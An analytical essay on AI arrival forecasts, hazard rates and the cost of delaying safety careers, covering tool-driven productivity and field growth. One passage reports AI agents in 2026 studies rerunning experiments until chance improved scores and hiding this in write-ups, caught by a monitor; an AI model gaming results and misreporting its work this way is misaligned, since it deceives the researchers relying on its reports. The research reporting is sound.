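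The median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system is November 2030, with a 25% chance of arrival by March 2028 and a 75% chance by October 2036. This implies a hazard of about 14% a year between March 2028 and November 2030, and about 11% a year from then to October 2036. Before March 2028 it is 15–20% a year, depending on which month in the second half of 2026 one counts from. These figures replace the 12% and 6% implied by the site's 2023 forecasts. However, a reader of the August update noted a Metaculus median of February 2033 on 4 September, so either the forecast moved by more than two years or he was looking at a different question.

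Forecasts from an expert panel surveyed in April and May 2026 imply much lower hazards. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 to remove the condition gives chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. This moves the median to about 2057, seven years later. The calculation is rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different experts.

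| Forecast | Event | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, March 2026 | AI matches top experts | 11% to January 2029, 15% to January 2033, 10% to January 2037 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | The same | 17% to end of 2027, 39% to November 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | The same, with no deliberate slowdown | 31–60% to end of 2027 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | 15–20% to March 2028, 14% to November 2030, 11% to October 2036 |
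| Ord, 2026 | AI able to take over and doubling the rate of progress | 3.5% for three years, 5.7% for two, 6.5% to 2038, then 1.8% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Most of an expert panel agrees that AGI exists | 1.7% to 2039, 2.6% to 2050, 2.7% to 2065, 2.0% to 2100 |

If the graduate plans a piece of work for the end of 2036, it has about a 24% chance of coming in time on the Metaculus figures, 55% on Ord's and 83% on the panel's. Some of the gap arises because the forecasts are for different events. The panel's definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system could transform AI research well before it met that standard.

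### How earlier forecasts fared

AI has mostly progressed faster than forecast in the past 18 months. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared his own and others' predictions with what happened. In August 2025 he expected the best score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, to reach 32% by the end of 2026, a higher forecast than most. It reached 94% by September. In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a question about when AI would solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind, and their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by December 2027 at 7%.

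Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that a good rule would have been to expect what they said would happen in six months to take 6 to 18 months.

Forecasts for 2025 alone look more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was close on most benchmarks. For FrontierMath it was 40%, and the actual top score was 40.7%. The clear exception was Cybench, where forecasts were 20 percentage points too low. Much of the error that Todd describes therefore seems to have built up in 2026, when progress continued at a pace that he and others had thought might not last.

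The expert panel with the lowest hazards in the table has the same problem. In spring 2026, its experts predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for one model on 8 May, before the survey closed. That is a good reason to think a hazard of 1.7% a year is too low.

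But benchmark scores are only indirect evidence about the hazard. Todd also notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Because capabilities exceeded the forecasts but economic effects did not, the record supports a higher hazard for automated AI research more strongly than for a transformed economy.

Bold forecasts have not always been accurate either. The AI Futures Project estimates that events have moved at 70–90% of the speed described in *AI 2027*. Lifland's earlier model predicted that superhuman coding would arrive in December 2028, but he chose 2030 because he doubted that the model accounted for everything. In August he thought 2030 was the better forecast. By November his group had moved its forecasts sharply earlier, so it is unclear whether a planner should correct them at all.

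### Why the hazard could rise and then fall

A steady trend towards an uncertain threshold produces a rising hazard. One of the August models from the AI Futures Project extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2, assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and guessed that an "automated coder" would arrive at an uplift of 20. An automated coder is AI that a leading company would keep for coding even if it had to fire its human software engineers instead. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

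The forecast date depends on the inputs. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from surveys of Anthropic staff, brings it forward to November 2027, while a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 32 delays it to September 2028. On these inputs, the chance of arrival is small until late 2027 and large for about a year after that. If companies still need their engineers in 2029, then either the trend has slowed or the threshold was wrong, and the hazard should fall because the model would no longer be a reason to expect arrival in any particular year.

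Kokotajlo's August percentiles for the superhuman AI researcher, from the version of the model that uses uplift, imply a hazard that rises and then falls. Readers of the AI Futures Project quoted them as a 10% chance by April 2027, 50% by November 2028 and 90% by September 2036. The hazard is about 15% a year until the first date, 31% a year between the first and second, and 19% a year between the second and third. Brendan Halstead, Lifland's co-author, gave the automated coder a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, which implies a hazard of 24% a year until 2030 and 13% a year from then until 2035.

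AI that speeds up AI research would make the hazard rise more steeply, because the trend would accelerate as the threshold came closer. METR's estimate suggests this has begun. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. Lifland and colleagues say this is five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings but later grew less comfortable with the conclusions people drew from them. He thinks more computing power for experiments probably drove part of the acceleration. If so, that part is not necessarily self-reinforcing, since better AI does not automatically supply more chips. He also objects that METR looked only at the automation of AI research. People who expect transformative AI to take a long time usually accept that this automation could come soon, but argue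 that reaching expert ability in everything else will then depend on slow processes, such as collecting data in other fields, so METR's findings give them no reason to change their minds. For someone with this view, the hazard of automated research has risen sharply, while the hazard of transformative AI has risen much less.

The inputs to AI progress should grow more slowly later on. Part of the past growth in computing power came from companies spending more and switching existing chip production to AI, and Ord points out that neither can continue indefinitely. The AI Futures Project builds slower growth of compute and human labour into its model, which spreads the later part of its forecasts over more years. If rapid growth has not produced transformative AI by the early 2030s, each later year will bring a smaller increase in inputs and so a smaller chance that transformative AI arrives.

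How much the slowdown matters depends on how many abilities AI still has to master. AI has gone from poor to near-perfect scores on one benchmark after another, but Ord argues that this doesn't show how many abilities remain. If only one remains, the hazard is high now and the slowdown hardly matters, but if ten remain, AI will still have many of them to master when progress slows.

Policy could also change the shape of the hazard. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on a proposal from Kokotajlo's group to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, requiring more openness from AI companies and spreading power among more companies and countries. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo, describe the aim as roughly a decade of slower, transparent development. If governments adopted the plan and kept to it, the hazard would be low until about 2040 and could then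 jump. Ord warns of a similar jump at the end of any moratorium, because computing power would have accumulated and many developers would be waiting just below the limit. He also thinks a long moratorium could become normal and easier to keep. Anyone who expects the jump should treat the hazard as postponed. For a long career, this can increase the value lost by starting late, even though it lowers the risk that transformative AI arrives before work in the 2030s is done.

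### Disagreement between forecasts

Disagreement between forecasters would make a planner's estimate of the hazard fall over time even if nothing about the world changed from year to year, as in the earlier example of someone unsure whether the yearly chance was 2% or 10%. Suppose she starts with equal weight on a constant 20% a year and a constant 2%. The chance of ten years without arrival is 10.7% at the higher rate and 81.7% at the lower one, so after ten such years her weight on the 20% rate would be 10.7 / (10.7 + 81.7), or 12%.

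| Years without arrival | Weight on the 20% rate | Hazard for the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 11.0% |
| 5 | 27% | 6.8% |
| 10 | 12% | 4.1% |
| 20 | 2% | 2.3% |

The same happens when she spreads her belief over a whole range of rates. If her belief about the rate follows an exponential distribution with mean k, so that low rates are more likely than high ones, averaging the survival curves gives

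S(t) = 1 / (1 + kt) and h(t) = k / (1 + kt)

The hazard never reaches zero, but it halves after 1/k years. With k at 11%, halving takes about nine years, and the hazard is about 5% after ten.

The correct method is to average the forecasters' survival probabilities, which implies that work in year 10 keeps 46% of its value and work in year 20 keeps 34%. A common mistake is to average the hazards once and apply that average to every year. At a constant 11% a year, the figures fall to 31% and 10%. The mistake makes long projects look much worse because it ignores the chance that the slower forecasters are right.

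The 2026 forecasts differ enough that uncertainty about which is right can make the estimated hazard fall sharply as years pass without transformative AI. If someone gives equal weight to a constant 31% a year, the low end of what Lifland and his colleagues imply, and the expert panel's 1.7%, her estimate starts at about 16% a year and drops to 6% after five years without arrival.

That fall assumes she learns nothing in those five years except that transformative AI has not arrived. In practice she will also see whether companies have automated their research and whether METR's measurements have kept rising. By 2031 she might reasonably estimate the hazard at above 16% if AI were doing nearly all AI research, or below 2% if progress had stalled. The 6% is an average over such cases, weighted by how likely they look today. It is the right figure for a plan she must settle now. If she can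 change the plan later, she can do better by waiting for some of that evidence before committing to the later parts.

### Which event is the deadline

The hazard depends on which event counts as the deadline, and the forecasts above refer to different events. The deadline could be the automation of AI research, the arrival of AI that could take over, or the wide deployment of AI across the economy. These events could come within months of each other or decades apart.

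In the AI Futures Project's model, Kokotajlo's estimates put superintelligence one year after the automated coder. If we swap in Lifland's lower estimate of how quickly AI improves at research taste (the skill of choosing promising experiments), the gap grows to 1.75 years. Forecasters on Metaculus expect 28 months between a weaker form of general AI and superintelligence, and the middle half of their distribution runs from 8 months to nearly ten years. Deployment could take longer still. Ord compares a newly built superintelligence to a brilliant graduate without work experience, and thinks it might need six months to 20 years to reach senior-level competence, depending on the job.

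The deadline depends on the work. Research on keeping AI systems under human control has to be ready before AI could take over. A law on mass unemployment could be passed after that point and still help, if people remained in charge. Anything meant to influence how companies automate AI research, such as a rule requiring human review of AI-designed training runs, should be in place before they automate it.

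If one event follows another by exactly L years, its survival curve is the earlier event's curve shifted L years later. The chance that the later event has not happened by year t is therefore the chance that the earlier one had not happened by year t − L. For example, if automated research has a constant hazard of 31% a year and AI able to take over follows exactly two years later, work done in year 3 has a 33% chance of preceding automated research and a 69% chance of preceding AI able to take over.

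The two-year gap between automated research and AI able to take over matters most for short plans. If automated research is the deadline, work in year 3 is worth 48% of work in year 1. If AI able to take over is the deadline, work in year 3 is worth 69% of work in year 1, because work in the first two years cannot come too late. After those two years, the gap raises every year's weight by the same factor, 2.1, so it doesn't affect a choice between year 5 and year 8.

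Some work loses value in stages. If automated research would destroy half the value of the graduate's work and AI able to take over would destroy the other half, the weight on year 3 is 51%, halfway between 33% and 69%.

### When later work keeps some value

The same reasoning covers work that stays useful after the last deadline. The weight given earlier for work that keeps a fraction q of its value, S(t) + q × (1 − S(t)), can also be written as

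q + (1 − q) × S(t)

This is the survival curve of someone who accepts the forecast except for giving a probability q that the deadline will never come. Value after the deadline therefore affects a plan in the same way as disagreement between forecasters. With an annual hazard of 31% and q at 0.25, the weights fall by 23% in the first year, 15% in the fourth and 2% in the eleventh.

It also makes the choice of forecast less important. The table gives the weight on work done in the third year from now.

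| Hazard per year | q = 0 | q = 0.25 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (expert panel) | 95% | 96% | 97% |
| 11% (Kokotajlo in March 2026) | 70% | 78% | 85% |
| 31% (low end of his group's range in November) | 33% | 50% | 66% |
| 60% (high end of that range) | 6% | 30% | 53% |

Raising the hazard from the low end of the November range to the high end cuts the value of third-year work by four fifths if work after the deadline is worthless, but by only one fifth if work after the deadline keeps half its value.

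## Productivity growth from experience and from AI tools

Most of the estimates so far of the value lost to delay rest on a guess that a person's output grows 30% a year until it reaches 100 times its starting level. They also assume that a novice in 2035 will produce exactly what a novice produces today. Output can grow because a person gains experience, which she gets a year late if she starts a year late. It can also grow because AI tools and the general understanding of the problem improve, and those improvements reach everyone on the same date, including people who haven't started.

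### Growth with experience

When productivity grows with experience, more of a career's value comes in its later years, so this growth determines which years' hazards matter most. The table shows the value lost from a one-year delay for five productivity profiles. Each career lasts 40 years and ends on a fixed retirement date.

| Output over the career | Constant 5% hazard | 2% for ten years, then 7% | 7% for ten years, then 2% |
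|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 5.7% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Grows 30% a year to 10 times | 6.0% | 6.6% | 4.7% |
| Grows 10% a year to 10 times | 6.7% | 7.3% | 5.4% |
| Grows 30% a year to 100 times | 6.8% | 8.0% | 5.0% |
| Grows 10% a year towards 100 times | 9.9% | 10.0% | 9.7% |

In the last row, output grows 10% a year and reaches only 41 times its starting level by the fortieth year, not 100 times, so this person is still improving when she retires. Under the constant hazard, her last year, which is her best, accounts for 5% of her career's expected value, compared with 2% for someone who peaks in year 19. This is why she loses so much value from a delay under all three hazards.

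The speed of improvement has little effect on the loss from delay. Someone who takes 25 years to become ten times as productive loses slightly more from a delay than someone who takes nine, because more of the slow improver's value comes near the end. Peak productivity matters more when the hazard changes. Raising the peak from 10 to 100 times the starting level, with growth of 30% a year, adds 1.4 percentage points to the loss from delay under the rising hazard but only 0.3 points under the falling one.

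These growth rates are guesses. Levin gave no data for his assumption that each of four promotions triples a person's impact, and Todd gave none for growth of 30% a year or a peak of 100 times. Four triplings over 20 years is about 25% a year, close to Todd's 30%, but Todd was replying to Levin and may have chosen a similar rate for that reason. Todd's later remark about how much influence a person gains from ten years of work towards a government post was also an impression. In policy, much of the gain probably comes in jumps, when someone gets a post with authority over a budget or a draft law, and a smooth curve leaves out the risk of never getting one.

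The Dutch conscripts' lost pay was consistent with earnings that rise about 5% a year. Pay probably rises more slowly than influence, so this is a rough lower bound on growth in output. If output grew by only 5% a year for 40 years, a one-year delay would still reduce the value of the work by 7.3% under a constant 5% hazard. For a long career under that hazard, the reduction therefore ranges from about 6% to 10% depending on these guesses about growth, and the most useful thing to know is whether the person will still be improving at the end of their career.

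### Growth with the calendar

Let a(t) be calendar productivity growth, the rise between year t − 1 and year t in what anyone can achieve, whatever their experience. Let A(t) be the accumulated effect, so that A(1) = 1 and A(t) = A(t − 1) × (1 + a(t)). A person in her kth year of experience then produces p(k) × A(t) in year t. If she starts now, her career is worth

V = p(1) × A(1) × S(1) + p(2) × A(2) × S(2) + … + p(N) × A(N) × S(N)

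A one-year delay moves her kth year of experience from year k to year k + 1. The work she does at that level of experience is then less likely to come in time, by the factor 1 − h(k + 1), but she does it with better tools, which multiply it by 1 + a(k + 1). The product of the two factors is close to 1 − (h − a) when both rates are small. As in the original rule, the Nth year of experience drops out altogether. The delay cost becomes

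D ≈ w(1) × (h(2) − a(2)) + … + w(N − 1) × (h(N) − a(N)) + w(N)

where w(k) is now p(k) × A(k) × S(k) / V. In words, the delay cost is the average of the hazard minus calendar growth, weighted by how much of the career's value is at stake each year, plus the final year's share. To make it exact, add h × a to each bracket.

The next table applies the exact version to the profile that grows 30% a year to 100 times, under a constant 5% hazard.

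| Calendar growth per year | Part from average of h − a | Part from final year | Delay cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.9% | 1.9% | 6.8% |
| 2% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 5.6% |
| 5% | 0.2% | 3.8% | 4.0% |
| 10% | −4.2% | 6.4% | 2.2% |

When tools improve by 10% a year, they improve faster than the hazard reduces the value of later work, so the first part turns negative. The total stays positive because calendar growth also makes the final year more valuable. This holds at any growth rate, provided output doesn't fall with experience. In any given year, someone who started promptly has the same tools as someone who started a year late, plus an extra year of experience, so she produces at least as much.

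This changes for someone who has only a fixed amount of time to give. Suppose an engineer can take two years away from her job at any time to work on safety. Delaying those two years by one year multiplies their expected value by (1 − h) × (1 + a), since the delay doesn't shorten her time on safety work. With calendar growth (a) of 25% a year, waiting a year raises the expected value of her contribution by 11% if the annual hazard (h) is 11%, and lowers it by 14% if the hazard is 31%. This calculation doesn't apply to someone planning a whole career in safety, who would lose a final year of work by waiting.

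Tool improvements that come soon have little effect on the delay cost for a researcher whose output grows greatly with experience. Suppose tools improve by 25% a year for five years and then stop, leaving everyone three times as productive. Under a constant 5% hazard, an hour of work at any given level of experience is then worth 2.4 times as much in year 6 as in year 1. But for a researcher whose output grows to 100 times its starting level, the delay cost falls only from 6.8% to 6.6%. The first five years supply less than 1% of her career's value, so she does nearly all her valuable work after the tools have improved, whether she starts now or next year. For someone with flat output, the same improvement cuts the delay cost from 5.7% to 2.1%. The improvement also matters more when the hazard is high. At 31% a year, the first five years supply nearly a third of the value even for the researcher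 with 100-fold growth, and her delay cost falls from 31% to 26%.

High calendar growth and a low hazard seldom coexist for long, because the same AI systems that help safety researchers also help companies build more powerful AI. A planner who expects tools to keep improving by 25% a year for two decades needs a reason to think transformative AI would not have arrived by then. The 10% row of the table is hard to believe because it assumes that tools make everyone 41 times as productive over a career while the hazard never rises above 5%.

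### When it pays to wait for better tools

The argument for waiting is older than the current AI boom. In 1999 five astronomers at the University of Arizona, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, showed that a long calculation can finish sooner if it starts later. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. If a calculation would take N months on today's machine, and the astronomers wait s months before they buy a computer and start, it finishes after

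T(s) = s + N × 2^(−s/18)

months. Waiting adds s but shortens the run. For a short calculation, the time saved is less than the wait. Setting the derivative to zero gives a threshold of 18 / ln 2, or about 26 months, and a best waiting time of 26 × ln(N / 26) months for anything longer. A calculation that would take 41.2 months today should wait a year. It then runs for 26 months and finishes 3.25 months earlier than if it had started at once.

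For tools that improve by a fraction *a* each year, the threshold is 1 / ln(1 + *a*) years. At 25% a year, the threshold is 4.5 years, so very few research projects are long enough to justify waiting. The result also depends on the improvement continuing. *Simulations* (2012), which repeats the argument for computer simulations in physics, warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point.

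The astronomers' result depends on buying one computer and keeping it to the end. If they could move a half-finished calculation to a newer machine at no cost, starting immediately would never delay its completion. Researchers usually have this flexibility, since they can switch to a better model the week it comes out. The original problem still arises for a safety group with a fixed budget for computing time, or one about to commit several years to building by hand a dataset that AI may soon be able to produce.

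An unknown deadline makes waiting less attractive if unfinished work has some value. Suppose the 41.2-month calculation produces useful results as it goes. Until month 32, someone who starts at once is ahead of someone who waits a year. The chance that transformative AI arrives before then is 13% with a hazard of 5% a year, but 63% with a hazard of 31%. If only the finished result counts, the deadline doesn't change which plan is better, because the plan that finishes first is also the most likely to finish in time.

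The second half of the astronomers' calculation didn't depend on the results of the first half. In safety research, however, early results often change which questions people ask next, and researchers can use a benchmark built this year in hundreds of later experiments. Waiting therefore delays other people's work too. This effect is strongest for research that has to happen in a fixed order.

### How fast AI tools are raising output

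In the best-known trial, the AI tools available between February and June 2025 slowed experienced open-source developers by 20%, according to METR (2026). METR began a larger trial in August 2025 but considers its results unreliable, because many developers refused to take part if it meant doing some tasks without AI. Their absence probably makes the measured speed-up too low. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated an average speed-up of 6% from the new data, and 12% on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

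Surveys give much larger figures. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they produced with AI than without it. The median answer was 2 times for March 2026, compared with a recalled 1.3 times for March 2025 and a predicted 2.5 times by March 2027. Their median answer for speed was 3 times. METR expected the speed figure to be higher because people use AI for extra tasks that go quickly but are worth little, such as making an interactive dashboard for their data.

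People are poor judges of how much AI tools speed up their work. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average. METR's own staff, who know that result well, reported the smallest gains of any group in its survey. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied to the survey, and they may not be typical.

However, calendar growth depends on how the figures change from year to year, so if everyone overstates their output with AI by the same factor, the exaggeration cancels. Taken literally, the answers give growth of 54% in the year to March 2026 and 25% in the following year. If the true gain over working without AI is always half of what people report, the multipliers become 1.15, 1.5 and 1.75, and growth is still 30% and then 17%. Either way, growth is well above the hazards in most of the forecasts discussed earlier, at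 least for a year or two.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to avoid self-reports. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Code is only part of research, so he treated a researcher's output as a product of coding and everything else:

output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, which he put at one half. Producing eight times as much code, with no change in other work, then multiplies output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. This multiplier stayed between 2.75 and 2.91 when he varied, over a wide range, how easily coding and other work can substitute for each other.

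Kwa's central estimate of the gain is lower, at about 2.5 times, because AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. If AI also writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same job, a rough figure based on METR's early-2025 trial, the gain drops to about 2 times. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions. In March 2026, Anthropic's staff had reported a median gain of 4 times, but Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* complains that it is unclear from public information what that figure means.

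When researchers become more productive, research speeds up by a smaller factor, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa cites an estimate that the overall pace of AI research rises with labour to the power 0.55. If the same holds for safety research, researchers who are 2.5 times as productive with the same computing budget get 1.7 times as much done. The exponent would be higher for theory and lower for work that trains large models.

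A safety researcher outside the leading companies gets those companies' best tools some months late. That lowers her output at any given date, but a constant lag doesn't change her growth rate. Policy work probably gains less from AI. AI can help someone draft a consultation response in an afternoon, but the committee still meets on the same day and officials still take years to trust an adviser. It therefore seems safer to use a lower a(t), and so a greater loss from delay, for a policy career than for a career in technical research.

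### What AI can do in safety research

AI systems can now carry out some alignment research from start to finish. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known failures in small open models, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief). Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and saw its scores on three to five benchmarks before trying again. A method didn't count if it made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

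For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight safety researchers, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the failures, spent up to eight hours developing a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. Running a team of five agents for long enough to beat the best human idea would therefore have cost about $130, excluding the chips, while a single human idea could cost $1,200.

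Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is lopsided. The human researchers submitted one version and never saw a score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. A fairer test would let the humans run experiments too. A second experiment is more telling. In 30 runs the agents started from a human idea, and in another 30 they chose their own direction, with about equally good results. For this kind of problem, a researcher who only supplies a starting idea seems to add very little.

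The agents mostly searched among known methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their attempts were variations on one approach from the existing literature. AI has done much worse on tasks that call for something new. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a training technique as good as a recently published human one that the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips. After adjusting for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

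Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and they disclosed little or nothing about this in their write-ups. Chen and colleagues found the same behavior in their agents, where it accounted for 26 of the 39 cases of cheating in 1,601 attempts. A separate monitor caught those cases. In Owen and Bye's test, people had to check every result by hand, which uses up some of the time AI saves.

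AI is also weak at judging which safety research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had safety researchers score AI-written research proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs and then revise their scores. They kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers were confident and the scores were far apart. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on which proposal was better 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human. Guessing would give 50%, and each model's margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so even the best model may not have beaten chance. The human figure also shows how much experts disagree, even on pairs chosen because the answer looked clear.

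Research outside safety suggests the same. *SoundnessBench* (2026) asked models to assess 327 machine-learning proposals, and on average they approved about 65% of those that experts considered unsound. A harsher prompt reduced that to 15% but led the models to reject more sound proposals. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models predicted the topics that each field would work on but seldom the concrete approaches. Expert reviewers thought the AI proposals fell furthest behind the human papers in their chance of success.

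### Which skills gain value

AI is taking over the work of testing many versions of a method against a fixed score, and much of the related coding and troubleshooting. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the company's research organisation used 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of human time. People still set the priorities and judged the results, and they had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

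The skills likely to gain value are therefore choosing problems, building tests that measure the right thing, and noticing when a convincing result is wrong. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar division of labour, in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods. Agents can't search this way for fixes to failures that have no benchmark, and the most dangerous failures may be ones nobody has seen yet.

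Checking research becomes more important as AI does more of it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated alignment research could go wrong even if the AI systems are not trying to sabotage it. Many alignment questions have no clear test of success, so people and AI could both overlook the same systematic mistakes and conclude that a dangerous system was safe. If they are right, a large increase in research output could make things worse unless the ability to check it grows too.

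Kwa's model can be used to estimate how much these skills gain in value. If coding and other work combine as in his simplest version, someone who becomes 10% better at everything except coding produces about 5% more, with or without AI. But with AI her output is already 2.8 times as high, so the 5% adds 2.8 times as much. If coding and judgement are harder to substitute for each other, researchers spend less of their time coding as AI speeds it up. In one of his cases, coding falls to 17% of their time, and the same 10% improvement raises output by 8%. If plentiful code can replace judgement, for example because trying every idea takes less effort than picking the best one, the improvement raises output by under 2%. Chen and colleagues' agents succeeded in a similar way, but only where they could easily test which ideas had worked.

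The effect of AI tools on delay cost depends on whether they replace what people learn through experience. If a person's output grows 30% a year until it reaches 10 times its starting level, the delay cost is 6.0% under a constant 5% hazard. If AI tools let everyone produce at that peak level from year 6, someone who starts a year late is behind only until then, and her delay cost falls to 1.9%. If AI instead makes experienced judgement more valuable and raises the peak to 100 times the starting level, the delay cost rises to 6.8%. The gap in judgement that Baig and colleagues measured supports the second case for now, though they think future models could close it. Someone who trains mainly to write and run experiments risks AI taking over that work before she has benefited enough to justify the training, and AI has already taken over a good deal of it.

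## How growth of the safety field lowers the value of later work

The value of one person's work also depends on how many others are working on the problem. If the field is ten times larger in 2036, one more researcher will probably matter less than she would today, even if her tools are much better. In 2023, Todd criticized on these grounds the shortcut that values a delayed career only by the chance that transformative AI has not yet arrived. He thought it understated the case for urgency because it gives equal value to every year of work before transformative AI arrives.

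### Bringing field-building forward

Todd guessed that the AI safety community was growing by at least 40% a year and, if AI came soon, would still be growing by 10–20% a year or more when it arrived. On that basis, doing a year of field-building one year earlier makes it 10–20% more valuable, and a year of labour now could be worth 3–10 times as much as a year of labour ten years from now. That range is a little high, because growth of 10–20% a year compounds to 2.6–6.2 times over ten years, and a factor of ten needs growth of 26% a year.

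An example shows why the growth rate at arrival matters. Suppose the field has 1,000 people and grows by 40% in the first year. Growth then slows steadily to 15% in the tenth year, when the field has about 11,100 people and transformative AI arrives. A recruiting drive that adds 400 people today puts the field a year ahead of schedule. If later growth depends only on the field's size, the field stays a year ahead, so at arrival it is larger by about one year's growth at 15%, or 1,700 people. That is 4.2 times as many as the same drive would have added just before arrival.

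Todd had made the same point to Levin in 2022, with an exception for a field that reaches a plateau. If growth stops before AI arrives, a head start makes the field reach its final size sooner but doesn't make it any larger at arrival. For example, a field of 1,000 people might grow by 20% a year for ten years and then stay at about 6,200. A one-year head start would increase the total work done by 20% if AI arrives after ten years, but by only 3.5% if it arrives after 30, because most of the work would then be done after growth stops.

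The argument also assumes that people in the field cause its growth. An early recruit leads to more recruits only by bringing in or training others, or by doing work that attracts them. If news about AI would have drawn the same newcomers anyway, an extra recruit in 2026 adds one person to the field in 2036 rather than four, though that person has had ten more years to work.

Conference papers suggest that outside causes account for much of the field's growth. In 2019, five of the nine AI safety papers at the three main machine-learning conferences had links to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. In 2026, 150 of 954 did. These links were found by searching affiliations and acknowledgements, which misses some, and safety organisations may have influenced researchers they never paid. Even so, most of the growth in papers now comes from people outside those organisations,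 so the field's growth rate is probably an upper limit on how fast one person's recruiting compounds.

### Whether the argument applies to direct work

A research result doesn't directly bring people into the field, so the argument applies to direct work only if returns to effort diminish in a particular way.

Suppose first that the benefit of safety work depends on the logarithm of all the work anyone does before arrival, so that each doubling of the total is worth the same. One more hour then adds an amount proportional to 1 divided by the total. The total includes every hour equally, whenever it took place. Once the arrival date is fixed, an hour in 2026 is worth exactly as much as an hour in 2035, however fast the field grows in between. (An uncertain date still favours the earlier hour, as in Bommier's model.)

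The date does matter if returns diminish within each year. Let L(t) be the number of workers in year t, and suppose that

progress in year t = L(t)^η

with η between 0 and 1, and that the progress of different years adds up. One more worker in year t then adds η × L(t)^(η − 1). If the field grows by a fraction g over a year, this amount changes by a factor of

(1 + g)^(−(1 − η))

which for small g is a fall of about (1 − η) × g. With growth of 20% and η = 0.3, a value used in modelling how to spread a whole field's effort over time, the approximation gives 14% a year. The exact figures are that a worker this year is worth 13.6% more than one next year, or equivalently that next year's worker is worth 12.0% less. Over ten years the factor is 3.6, near the bottom of Todd's range.

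Todd also argued that 100 people working for one year would achieve far less than 10 people working for ten years. Under the logarithmic model, the two plans are equally good because both involve 100 person-years of work. Under the other model, with η = 0.3, the small team makes 20 units of progress and the large one makes 4.

Which model fits better depends on the work. If each experiment depends on the last one's result, extra people can't speed it up much, and returns diminish within the year. The same goes for lobbying on a bill when legislators have time for only a few meetings. If a task splits into many separate parts, such as checking hundreds of software libraries for security flaws, the logarithmic model is closer because people can do the parts in any order. Most research agendas contain both kinds of work, so an η of 0.3 may be too low for the field as a whole. With η = 0.8, growth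 of 20% lowers the value of one more worker by only 3.6% a year.

### Adding crowding to the delay-cost rule

The crowding rate, c(t), is the yearly fall in the value of one more worker's effort as the field grows. When returns diminish within each year,

c(t) ≈ (1 − η) × g(t)

where g(t) is the field's growth from year t − 1 to year t. Crowding lowers the value of later work just as the hazard does, so it enters the delay-cost rule with the same sign:

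D ≈ w(1) × (h(2) + c(2) − a(2)) + … + w(N − 1) × (h(N) + c(N) − a(N)) + w(N)

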